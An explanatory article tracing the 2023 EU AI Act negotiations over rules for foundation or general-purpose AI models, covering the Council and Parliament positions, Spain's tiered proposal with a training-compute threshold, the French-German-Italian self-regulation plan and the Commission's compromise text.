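# The 2023 compromise on very capable foundation models in the EU AI Act

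## How the AI Act talks came to turn on foundation models

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the governments of the member states sit, then had to agree on a common text, which they did in December 2023 after six months of talks. One of the last open questions was whether the law should put duties on companies that build large, general AI models, and whether companies that build the most capable ones should have more duties. The Commission's proposal had hardly touched this question. Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, proposed a stricter tier for the most capable models in October. France, Germany and Italy answered in November with a plan for self-regulation. The final law kept two tiers, and it presumes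 that a model belongs in the upper one if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

For most of 2023 the negotiators called such a model a foundation model. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021, according to IEEE's reference page *Foundation models*, because developers had begun to train one general model and adapt it to many tasks instead of training a separate model for each. Some of a foundation model's abilities appear only as it grows, without anyone having designed them. Because many products rely on a few models, a defect in one model can appear in every product that uses it. GPT-4, for example, is a foundation model, and ChatGPT is a product that OpenAI runs on such models. The final law instead uses the term "general-purpose AI model" (GPAI model), which means much the same.

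### A law graded by use

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted specific uses of AI into four levels of risk. It banned uses with unacceptable risk, set detailed requirements for high-risk uses, asked for some transparency in limited-risk uses and left minimal-risk uses largely alone. Kutterer recalls in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the Commission expected high-risk applications to make up no more than 5% to 15% of all applications.

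A system's risk level depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A program sold to rank job applicants is high-risk, while one sold to sort holiday photographs is not, even if the two work in much the same way. This approach comes from EU product-safety law, which places responsibility on the manufacturer of a finished product.

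A foundation model has no single purpose to assess for risk. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* (2023), from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, called the draft a poor fit because customers can easily adapt such a model to a great many uses, each with its own risks. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* (2024) similarly argues that product-safety rules work for single-purpose products because an assessor can examine the risks of that one purpose.

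The proposal could also require a provider to supply information it didn't have. Suppose a software firm builds a tool for ranking job applicants on a model it rents from OpenAI. Under the proposal, the software firm is the provider and must give the authorities evidence about data quality and accuracy, but only OpenAI knows how it trained the model. The proposal asked suppliers of pre-trained models to do little more than "cooperate, as appropriate". Kutterer traces this to the state of the technology in 2021, when the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers, and assumed that the firm building the final system would obtain whatever information it needed.

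### The Council's Article 4b

The member states took up general-purpose AI in late 2021. According to Taylor Wessing, a law firm that followed the drafts, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, added an article that excluded general-purpose AI from the Act unless someone put it on the market for a use that the Act covered. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, reversed this and extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. The Czech Republic chaired next and wrote the version that ministers adopted unanimously on 6 December 2022 as the Council's general approach, its position for the talks with Parliament.

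The member states' ambassadors settled the Council's text on 18 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January and that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators. The Council thus entered the talks with rules written before the release of ChatGPT, which had become central to the debate.

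Those rules, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), concern systems, not models. A general-purpose AI system is one that its provider intends for generally applicable functions, such as translation, speech recognition or question answering, and that others may use in many contexts and build into many other systems. Article 4b covers such a system only if it may serve as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The system must then meet the high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission has adapted them to general-purpose systems through an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation over which the member states have a say through a committee. The Commission would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to do this. One attraction of this route, according to the Council's cover note, was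 that the member states would keep "the final say".

Article 4b also required providers to keep technical documentation for ten years and to give the makers of high-risk systems the information they needed to comply. Since a general-purpose system has no single intended purpose, the article replaced the requirements' references to intended purpose with the system's possible high-risk uses. The Council had kept the use-based scheme and extended it to general-purpose AI.

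Article 4c exempted providers from Article 4b if their instructions excluded all high-risk uses in good faith. Kutterer concludes that model providers could have avoided regulation through their use policies. Excluding these uses was an obvious first step for a company that wanted to stay outside the rules, but Kutterer's conclusion may be overstated. The exclusion did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse, and the maker of a chatbot with millions of users would have struggled to deny having such reason. A provider who learned of misuse also had to act against it.

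### The Parliament's Article 28b

Parliament worked more slowly and so had time to react to ChatGPT. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the Act through Parliament, told Euronews that the reason for the new rules was that foundation models had become a significant factor only after the Commission published its proposal (Fleming-Jones, in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*).

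Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The vote only set Parliament's mandate for the talks, although Knowledge Ecology International's *New EU AI legislation*, which reprints the main amendments, describes it as the passing of legislation. The Commission's preamble had tied the risks of AI to its "specific application and use". The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) added "the level of technological development", a small change that shows how the thinking had moved.

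Parliament's definition had three parts, which Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* reproduces: training on broad data at scale, a design that aims at generality of output, and adaptability to a wide range of tasks. Article 28b put duties on the provider of every model that met it, before release and whatever the eventual use. Open-source models fell under the article as well, and so did models inside a larger product. The provider had to:

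- identify and reduce the risks that it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment or to democratic government and the rule of law, and document those that remained;
- check its data sources for suitability and bias;
- design and test the model for appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity;
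- reduce energy use and waste, once the relevant standards existed;
- write technical documentation and instructions for downstream providers, and keep the documentation for ten years;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models also had to build in safeguards against illegal content, meet the Act's transparency rules and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

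Bruegel thought that a company could, up to a point, assess a model's risks without knowing how it would be used. Its example was GPT-4. Over 60% of websites are in English, so OpenAI knew before any customer used the model that its training data had a language bias. Bruegel had more concerns about the article's breadth. It warned that applying the duties in full to every provider might hold back innovation and entrench leading firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also found that the duties lacked detail. It suggested reserving the full burden for "systemically important" models, much as the EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on very large online platforms. The Spanish presidency's October proposal took a similar approach.

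Neither starting position had a separate tier for very capable models or used computing power to decide which models its rules covered. The Council regulated systems with possible high-risk uses and left the details to later secondary legislation. Parliament regulated the models themselves, before anyone built them into a system, and wrote the requirements into the law. A presidency note of 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), observed that the two approaches addressed different parts of the value chain but seemed to respond to the same concerns. They could be combined, since both texts already required upstream developers to help the companies that built on their work.

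### Trilogues, the presidency and the vote

Parliament and Council must approve an EU law of this kind in identical wording. They usually negotiate that wording in trilogues, closed-door meetings that the Commission also joins. Political trilogues deal with the contested points, and officials meet between them to prepare drafts. In October 2023, for instance, officials held four technical meetings in the two weeks after the third political trilogue.

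The presidency negotiates for the Council in these talks, within a mandate agreed by the member states. Member states hold the presidency in turn for six months. Sweden had it when the trilogues began in June 2023, and Spain took over in July. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the Spanish presidency dated 17 October, describes the process. Spain consulted the national delegations, both in a working party and informally, then described possible "landing zones" for a compromise and asked for feedback from the Permanent Representatives Committee, in which the member states' ambassadors sit. After the next trilogue, officials would draft the wording, and Spain would return to the ambassadors for a revised mandate.

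Before a trilogue deal can become law, the ambassadors must endorse the text, and the presidency must then inform Parliament that the Council will accept it if Parliament adopts it in exactly that form. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the note that put the compromise before the ambassadors that January, sets out these steps. A presidency that concedes too much in December can therefore lose the ambassadors' vote in the new year.

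The Council decides by qualified majority. At least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27) must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority needs at least four states that together have more than 35% of the population. France, Germany and Italy have a little under half of the EU's population between them, so in November 2023 they needed only one more government, however small its country, to block the Act. An abstention would have had the same effect as a vote against, because only votes in favour count towards the majority.

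The negotiators had little time, because Belgium was to take over the Council presidency in January 2024 and the European elections were due in June. Taylor Wessing warned that failing to reach a deal at the December trilogue could delay the Act considerably or even keep it from passing.

### Training compute

A stricter tier needs a test of which models belong in it. The proposals of autumn 2023 relied mainly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication.

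FLOP, a total count of floating-point operations, is easy to confuse with FLOPS, the number performed per second. Multiplying FLOPS by the time in seconds gives the total. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOPS for 10^6 seconds, about eleven and a half days, performs 10^21 FLOP, and ten thousand such chips perform 10^25 FLOP in the same time. Real chips rarely sustain their top speed, so a careful estimate also multiplies by the fraction of it they reach.

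The Council's papers add to the confusion by using "FLOPs", with a small s, for the total number of operations. Kutterer, explaining the agreed threshold, expands the same letters as operations per second and describes them as a measure of processing speed. On that reading, the threshold would measure how fast a developer's computers are, regardless of how long the training run lasts.

Researchers used compute as a rough measure of capability because models trained with more of it had tended to perform better across many tasks, and there was no reliable way to predict or measure capability directly. Before releasing a model, developers also know how much compute went into it, but not how many people will use it.

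### Dates, June to December 2023

This section uses the Council's numbering of the trilogues. Some press reports number them differently, and Fleming-Jones calls the 24 October meeting the fifth. The dates from 5 to 21 November come from Taylor Wessing.

- **14 June:** Parliament adopts its position, and the first political trilogue follows immediately.
- **18 July:** The second trilogue settles most of the chapter on support for innovation.
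- **2–3 October:** The third trilogue, in Strasbourg, fails to settle which systems count as high-risk.
- **17 October:** The presidency sends the ambassadors its outline of stricter duties for very capable foundation models.
- **24 October:** The fourth trilogue discusses the outline in Brussels.
- **5 November:** The presidency presents a draft text.
- **9 November:** Opposition to rules for foundation models, led by France, Germany and Italy, surfaces in a Council working party.
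- **19 November:** The Commission offers a compromise text that replaces "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model".
- **21 November:** Negotiators from the three institutions discuss the Commission's text.
- **29 November and 1 December:** The ambassadors give the presidency a revised mandate.
- **6–8 December:** The fifth and final trilogue ends in a political agreement in the night of 8 to 9 December.

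## The Spanish proposal for stricter duties on very capable models

On 17 October 2023 the Spanish presidency sent the ambassadors its outline of a compromise, in Council of the European Union document 13921/23. Spain kept the Council's rules for general-purpose systems because it thought they divided responsibility fairly between developers and the companies that build high-risk products on their work. It added rules for the models themselves. Spain wanted every developer of a foundation model to share information, because a company cannot build a safe and lawful product on a model it knows too little about. It was also concerned that models with especially high capabilities, or with capabilities that nobody yet fully understood, might carry systemic risk, such as a danger to life or public health at large, or disinformation on a scale that harms democratic processes.

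Whether the proposal still regulated by risk was disputed from the start. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a reply to the proposal, called tiers a radical departure from the Act's original approach, because neither a model's size nor its popularity predicts its risk. Kutterer disagrees, arguing that systemic risks are inherently not confined to one use, so adding a category for them broadens the range of risks the law covers but keeps its risk-based approach.

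### Three groups and their duties

Parliament had defined a foundation model partly by how its developer trained it. Spain suggested defining it only by its ability to "competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks", and leaving the tests of breadth and competence to implementing acts. It then proposed duties for three groups. Much of the outline concerns red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm.

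| Group | Proposed duties |
|---|---|
| All foundation models | Before release: document the model and its training, including the results of internal red-teaming, and evaluate it with standard protocols and tools. After release: give downstream providers information and documentation, and let them test the model. |
| Very capable foundation models | All of the above. Before release or retraining: regular external red-teaming by vetted testers, with the results going to a new AI Office, and a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones. After release: regular compliance controls by independent auditors or researchers, which the AI Office organises. |
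| GPAI systems used at scale | Regular external red-teaming by vetted testers, with the results going to the AI Office, and a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones. |

Under the compliance controls, auditors would check whether a provider had met its transparency duties, but the outline did not ask them to judge whether the provider had reduced the risks enough. The presidency admitted that knowledge of systemic risks, and of the tools for dealing with them, was still evolving. It therefore wanted the AI Office to bring the providers of very capable models together to compare practices and write a voluntary code of conduct, which the Commission would endorse and the Office would monitor. This code was meant to help companies carry out a legal duty, whereas the codes that France, Germany and Italy proposed a month later were meant to replace such duties.

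Systems used at scale, such as a popular chatbot, were the least settled group. Spain suggested a threshold of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, with both figures in square brackets to mark them as provisional. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, uses the same two numbers but requires a platform to reach both. Users are easy to count when they reach a system through the provider's servers, but harder to count when they download the software and run it themselves. The presidency said that someone would still have to develop a method for such cases. A provider above the threshold could ask for an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the risks of wide adoption. The duties might also extend to smaller systems whose risks could not be dealt with in the underlying model.

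Google wanted negotiators to drop the group for systems used at scale. It argued that nobody had identified a specific risk that comes with scale, since millions of people may use one system for trivial tasks while a handful of officials use another for critical ones. Google was likely to come under these rules, but its objection has some force. Ten thousand registered businesses is not many for a successful software product, so a young company selling an assistant built on someone else's model could have had to pay for external red-teaming. The presidency saw part of the problem and called for more thought about how to divide risk management between model and system without overburdening small firms. The final law has no separate group for systems used at scale, but the Council of the European Union's note of 28 November reused the figure of 10,000 business users as a test for models.

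Three further proposals applied whatever a model's capabilities:

- **High-risk uses.** Every provider of a GPAI system would state whether customers may put it to high-risk uses. One that allowed such uses would have to meet the high-risk requirements for each of them. One that excluded them would have to detect and prevent them, which made the exemption in the Council's Article 4c harder to exploit.
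- **Copyright.** EU law lets developers copy works for data mining unless the rights holder opts out. Providers would have to show that they respected these opt-outs, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content.
- **AI-generated content.** Providers would have to make sure that others could detect their systems' output as artificial, as far as this was technically feasible.

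### How a model would enter the stricter tier

The presidency called a model very capable if its abilities go beyond the state of the art and people may not yet fully understand them. No one could apply this directly as a legal test, so Spain turned to training compute as a substitute and built a procedure around it:

1. The law sets a threshold in FLOP and presumes that any foundation model that reaches it is very capable.
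2. The provider of such a model must notify the AI Office.
3. In the notification, the provider may rebut the presumption by showing that the model should not count as very capable despite the compute that went into it.
4. The Office may, exceptionally, treat a model below the threshold as very capable, notably after an investigation prompted by a warning from scientists.
5. Implementing acts lay down better ways of measuring capabilities as these appear, and the threshold changes with them after consultation with experts and stakeholders.

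If a model was above the threshold, the provider had to argue that the stricter duties should not apply to it; otherwise, the Office had to find a reason to impose them. The outline did not specify how much time the Office would have to answer a rebuttal, or whether the provider could release the model in the meantime.

Kutterer compares the right of rebuttal, which remained in the December deal, with a similar right in the Digital Markets Act. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a company that disputes its designation has to go to court. Kutterer suggests that the negotiators may have chosen the milder option because so little was known about which risks are unique to highly capable models.

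Spain suggested setting the threshold at the amount of compute that people expected the best models of 2024 and 2025 to need, but didn't give a number. The aim was to cover the most advanced models when the Act entered into force. Read literally, the proposal might have excluded GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, because it was the state of the art rather than beyond it. The presidency also acknowledged that its measure was weak, since it was based on very recent research on large language models alone.

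For comparison, *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), written for the think tank Riesgos Catastróficos Globales during the same talks, proposed an initial threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which only seven existing models had passed. Bas expected the threshold to change over time. There would be reason to lower it as better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, but also to raise it as regulators came to understand older models and how to manage them.

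The outline proposed two other metrics that could supplement compute. One was the amount of training data, which some researchers did not expect to change in the coming years. The other was the number of high-risk applications built on a model, as a sign of its potential effect on users. To count these, the EU would have had to require anyone registering a high-risk system to name the underlying model. This second metric would have classified models partly by their uses, which were the Act's original concern. But the applications appear only after a model's release, too late to trigger the duty to test before release.

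### The AI Office

The Act left the supervision of AI systems to national authorities. Spain wanted to keep that arrangement in general, but proposed that the AI Office be the single supervisor for foundation models and systems used at scale. It argued that the models were complex enough to justify gathering the expertise in one place. The Office would be able to demand documents, organise the compliance controls and investigate when it received an alert. It could then order corrective action, including the suspension of a model as a last resort.

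It would also keep a register of vetted red-testers. The presidency took this idea from the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to prioritise reports of illegal content from organisations known as "trusted flaggers". Its other tasks would include developing standard evaluations, collecting complaints from citizens and running a forum with open-source developers.

The Office would be part of the Commission but present itself as a separate organisation, with its own online presence. Spain argued that this would save the cost of setting up a new agency and let the Office draw on staff who already enforced other digital laws. Levies on very capable models and on systems used at scale could pay for the additional staff. Bas instead recommended a body independent of the Commission, with its own legal personality.

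### Who devised the tiers

The Commission may have thought of the tiers before the Spanish presidency did, although they are usually called Spanish. The best evidence is Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), published on 3 October, two weeks before the presidency's note. It reports that the Commission proposed the idea orally at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October. Good practices such as documentation and testing would apply to all foundation models. Further requirements, such as evaluation or audits by third parties, would apply to models and general-purpose systems with a significant impact. The threshold was not yet clear, though size "could be a criterion". The member states were to hear about the option on 6 October.

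This account is third-hand. Open Future, a think tank that works on open-source and open-data policy, relied on a consultancy's newsletter, which quoted unnamed sources in the French outlet Contexte. Still, the report came out before the Spanish note and closely matches its contents, including the separate mention of general-purpose systems. Open Future also said the idea resembled one it had put forward in July, which suggests that the idea of tiers was already circulating.

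Kutterer writes that the Commission guided the December deal alongside the Spanish proposals, but that the Commission's contribution is not publicly available. On 1 December Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, attributed a two-tier approach to both the Commission and the Spanish presidency. The Commission had by then circulated its own text of 19 November, so this may not be evidence of its role in October. The Commission probably supplied the basic idea and Spain worked it into a proposal, but no public document settles the matter.

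### The case for tiers

Supporters' first argument was that whoever can fix a problem should be responsible for it. The Mozilla Foundation pointed out that some risks arise from the way a product is used, while others arise during a model's development and are part of the model. The firm that builds a hiring tool on a rented model, for example, takes on any bias the model learned in training. A law that puts the whole duty on the firm requires it to repair a flaw it did not cause and may be unable to fix. The company that trained the model can examine the training data and retrain it, and every customer benefits.

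Tiers also addressed the complaint that Parliament's Article 28b imposed the same requirements on small developers as on OpenAI. Bas argued that because a top tier would cover only a handful of providers, it would relieve smaller ones and could justify even stricter requirements for those it covered. Only a few companies could afford to train such models, so they could presumably afford the testing too. Kutterer makes a similar point about the final deal, which she thinks burdens a small number of companies and helps everyone who builds on their models.

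Researchers, think tanks and campaign groups made this case in an open letter in November, when the tiers were in danger. Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* (2023) quotes the letter's central passage, in which the signatories called the Spanish proposal "a balanced approach" that refined Parliament's position. They contrasted it with that autumn's non-regulatory efforts, in which they included the G7's code of conduct and the new British and American AI safety institutes. They saw a chance for Europe to pass the first general law covering foundation models. According to *Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks* (2023), they also urged governments to resist lobbying by large technology companies.

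The argument is most convincing for companies that buy access to a model, since they would receive information and a better-tested product. It is weaker for small companies that train their own. Spain's basic duties applied to every foundation model. In a joint statement, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the European AI Forum, the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies complained that the duties were too vague to plan for and would raise costs.

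The European AI Forum accepted tiers but wanted to divide models by openness rather than compute. Developers who published their model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have only the basic duties. Developers of closed models would also need external red-teaming by vetted testers, a risk-mitigation system and independent audits, nearly the same duties that Spain had proposed for very capable models. In late October, at least some European developers were therefore prepared to accept binding rules of this kind for other developers.

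### From outline to draft articles

Reports of an agreement began appearing before the trilogue of 24 October. Gulf News wrote that negotiators had backed extra constraints, modelled on the Digital Services Act, for the biggest AI systems, while trying not to overburden start-ups. Its unnamed sources said the agreement was preliminary and that no written draft existed.

The meeting did little to change this. IAPP's *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023) reports that the negotiators agreed on how to classify high-risk systems but developed only "general guidance" on foundation models. Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*, written a month later, says that a deal on tiers had seemed within reach. The apparent consensus was only among negotiators, since the member states had not yet given the presidency a mandate to accept tiers.

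On 5 November, Spain turned the six pages of ideas into draft articles, which renamed the very capable models "high-impact" foundation models. Taylor Wessing lists documentation, copyright, registration in an EU database and the assessment of systemic risks among the duties. The registration requirement came from Parliament's Article 28b and was not among the duties in the October outline.

A text on governance followed on 7 November. According to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission alone would investigate providers and enforce the rules, on its own initiative or after a complaint. It could require access to a model, order a provider to comply and impose sanctions. Internal or qualified external teams would red-team high-impact models, whereas the October outline had required external teams. Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish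 presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* adds that a scientific panel would advise on high-impact models and watch for safety problems, and that the text did not yet set the size of the penalties. The article gives GPT-4 as an example of such a model, so by November people evidently expected the stricter tier to cover models already on the market.

It was still undecided how to tell a high-impact model from any other. On 8 November Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, sent their colleagues a reply to the Spanish draft with four criteria: the amount of training data, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the computing resources used and performance on benchmarks. Only the last measures what a model can do. The reply also mattered politically because Parliament had begun with the same duties for every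 foundation model, and its negotiators were now working out which models should face stricter ones. They were due to discuss the text with other members on 9 November, the day the opposition led by France, Germany and Italy surfaced in the Council.

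## The French, German and Italian case for self-regulation, and the concessions that followed

On 9 November 2023, several governments, led by France, Germany and Italy, opposed any rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party. The technical talks with Parliament then collapsed. *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that Parliament's representatives ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. It identifies this as the working party meeting, but members of Parliament do not sit in Council working parties, and the law firm DLA Piper dates the breakdown to 10 November.

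Taylor Wessing and Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* both call the governments' move a sudden U-turn. That description fits the mood after the October trilogue, but the governments had never given Spain a mandate to negotiate tiered rules.

Germany's position was still fairly open a week later. On 15 November Anna Christmann of the economy ministry told a committee of the German parliament that the government wanted to treat the development of models separately from their application. For development, it wanted rules on transparency and basic information, where Christmann saw common ground with the European Parliament. The minutes of the meeting, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), also show the economic worry behind the debate. Reinhard Brandl, a member of the conservative opposition, said that 73% of models were American and 15% Chinese. Brandl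 thought the better question was how to bring more development to Europe rather than how to regulate the few European models.

### Lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Two young companies that trained their own foundation models, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had good access to their governments.

Mistral's best-connected lobbyist was Cédric O, France's state secretary for digital affairs until May 2022. He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026), the record of a parliamentary hearing. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office in the summer of 2023 and put O in charge of EU relations. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign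 group that tracks business lobbying, reports that O had called for more regulation as state secretary, and that he later helped to launch an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. It also reports that France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying former colleagues in government. Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist senator, accused O and Mistral of trying to weaken the law, as PYMNTS reported.

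Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries twelve times between June and November 2023, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count. Those it met included Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the ministers for economic and digital affairs. Jonas Andrulis, the company's founder, met the whole cabinet at its August retreat. The German group LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate only the uses of models, and the government later took the same view.

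Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies "tipped the scales". This is a reasonable inference from the access they had and the similarity of the arguments. The most direct evidence comes from Stanislas Polu, founder of the French AI company Dust. After a dinner with President Macron to which Mistral was also invited, Polu wrote that he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state announce it the next. His remark suggests influence on Macron but doesn't tie the announcement to the AI Act.

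The European AI Forum's statement of 24 October, which Aleph Alpha co-signed, complicates this account. It accepted tiers in principle and even external red-teaming for closed models, yet a few weeks later the German government rejected tiers altogether. Either Aleph Alpha asked for more in private than in public, or ministers had reasons of their own, such as the wish Brandl had expressed for a European AI industry.

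### The joint paper

France, Germany and Italy circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, on 18 November. The document of about two pages is a non-paper, an informal text in which governments can propose a position without formally committing to it. The three governments welcomed the Act and thanked Spain for seeking a compromise, but opposed two tiers for foundation models.

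France, Germany and Italy argued mainly that the risks of AI lie in its application "rather than in the technology itself". They could therefore accept rules for general-purpose systems, much as the Council had in 2022, but not for models. The German industry association Bitkom supported them, arguing that a model's developer cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of everything others build on it.

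Bitkom was right about that, but, as supporters of tiers had argued, a company that only rents a model can't repair its flaws. For example, a way of phrasing requests that switches off a model's safeguards may work in every product built on that model. Stanford CRFM pointed out that model developers often have more bargaining power, so a small customer can't easily secure help by contract either. It called placing all the burdens on application developers "myopic", and quoted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thought an exemption for foundation models went "completely against the European values of protecting the public". Bareis (2023), in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, added that the plan would shift compliance and liability costs from the largest AI companies to thousands of small firms and public agencies. The governments' premise is a good reason to regulate applications,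 but it doesn't show that doing so is enough.

The governments also objected to "un-tested norms", and wanted a framework in which European companies could emerge and compete. The duties were untested, since Spain had admitted in October that knowledge of systemic risks was still evolving. There was less evidence that they would harm European developers. In an industry letter of 23 November, DigitalEurope (2023) warned against regulating new European companies "out of existence", and cited Commission data showing that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to bring one AI product to market under the Act. But that figure is for a product, not a model, and the firms that make such products might well pay more if model developers had no duties.

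Stanford CRFM challenged developers to name the specific requirements that would cost so much. It rated most of the disclosures on its own list for all foundation models as "minimal cost", since developers already record the information for their own purposes. This estimate left out legal staff. The duties for the upper tier were the most disputed, and neither the centre nor the developers had a reliable figure for them, though the centre expected their cost to be small compared with that of building the models.

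### How "mandatory self-regulation" would have worked

In place of statutory duties, the governments proposed what they called "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They pointed to two models for the codes: the G7's Hiroshima process, which had produced a voluntary code for AI developers that October, and Article 69 of the draft Act, which encouraged voluntary codes for systems outside the high-risk category. The plan had five steps:

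1. Every developer of a foundation model publishes a model card, a document that describes how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The examples of its contents include the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias and red-teaming for security.
2. An AI governance body may help to write guidelines and may check the cards. Companies can report breaches to it, and it makes suspected violations public.
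3. During an observation period, whose length the governments left open, nobody faces sanctions.
4. If developers repeatedly breach the transparency requirements and do not correct the breaches, the EU analyses what went wrong and assesses the impact of possible remedies.
5. The EU may then set up a system of sanctions.

"Mandatory" thus referred to the duty to publish a card. The card would have to offer "some level of transparency and security", and developers' own best practices would determine the rest. Even repeated breaches would have led only to work on a system that could impose fines later. That system would probably have needed new legislation, and the AI Act itself took three years from proposal to law.

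Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions, and argued that companies had long used ethical codes to avoid regulation. He overstated the case in writing that the plan had no external check, because the governance body could examine the cards and publish suspected violations. Bad publicity can hurt a company that sells to other businesses. But the governments did not propose a right of access to the models, so the body would have struggled to discover that a developer had left an unfavourable test result off a card. In a letter that Bareis quotes, AI experts told the German government on 28 November that a weakened or failed Act would count as "a historic failure" if it left out foundation models.

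According to a Reuters report on the joint paper, carried in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), the three governments also feared that rules covering only large, mostly American providers would hurt the small European ones they exempted, because customers might trust the exempt companies less and take their business elsewhere. The full text of the joint paper doesn't contain this argument, so it may come from another version or from officials.

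This was a weak objection to the tiers under discussion, because Spain's basic duties covered every foundation model, so a small provider could still have shown customers that it met the law. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, argued that tiers would help competitors to the major companies emerge "without onerous restrictions". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, also wanted requirements for foundation models. Many of its members would presumably buy such models rather than train them.

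### Three governments and a missing fourth

The three governments represented enough people to block the Act but needed a fourth state to join them. If only these three had voted against it, the other 24 could have adopted it while representing about 53% of the EU's population, instead of the 65% normally required.

Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) nevertheless judged on 21 November that there would be no qualified majority for statutory rules on foundation models. This implies at least one more government would have joined France, Germany and Italy in opposing them, or abstained. No vote tested this, but the threat worked anyway because Spain could not risk losing the ambassadors' vote in the new year.

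The three governments could not impose their own plan, because Parliament also had to approve the law and its negotiators rejected self-regulation. On 15 November, Brando Benifei, one of those negotiators, had mentioned a possible way to resolve the dispute, which was to leave foundation models out of the Act and deal with them later through implementing acts, but he did not want that outcome. If neither side compromised, the Act would not pass before the European elections.

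### The Commission's text and the presidency's note

The Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November. Its text replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and stayed close to the definition Spain had suggested in October. Fortune (2023) treated the two terms as synonyms. The presidency later explained that the new term kept the law technology-neutral. The change may also have made the compromise easier to accept for governments that had publicly opposed tiers "for foundation models".

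The Commission also borrowed from the joint paper. Developers of all GPAI models would keep technical documentation in the form of model cards, and codes of practice would support the rules. DLA Piper reports that, in a working document on 24 November, members of Parliament set two conditions for accepting codes. The codes had to supplement transparency duties for all models, not replace them, and small firms, civil society and academics had to draft the codes.

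On 28 November, Spain presented the ambassadors with a revised version (Council of the European Union document 16097/23), which it said contained "only very limited obligations". Providers of all GPAI models would have to evaluate and document their models, inform downstream providers, respect copyright, summarise their training data and mark AI-generated output. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to help the Commission prepare the codes, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks.

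Spain's October proposal to require regular external red-teaming by vetted testers had been dropped. Red-teaming now appeared only in an annex on documentation. Providers were to describe any internal or external adversarial testing there "where applicable", so a provider that had done none would have had nothing to describe.

Under a code of practice, unlike the code of conduct in the joint paper, the duties remained in the law. A provider that followed a code approved by the Commission would have a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities would assume it met the duties the code covered. Other providers would have to show the Commission that they complied in another adequate way, which could include self-regulation. The Commission would invite all providers to take part in the codes, while civil society "may support the process", which was much less than Parliament had asked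 for.

The note's second annex dropped the regular compliance controls by independent auditors. Instead, the Commission could choose to evaluate a model after its release, either because the provider's documents were not enough to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It could appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface. If an evaluation raised serious concern, the Commission could require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Downstream providers could also lodge complaints.

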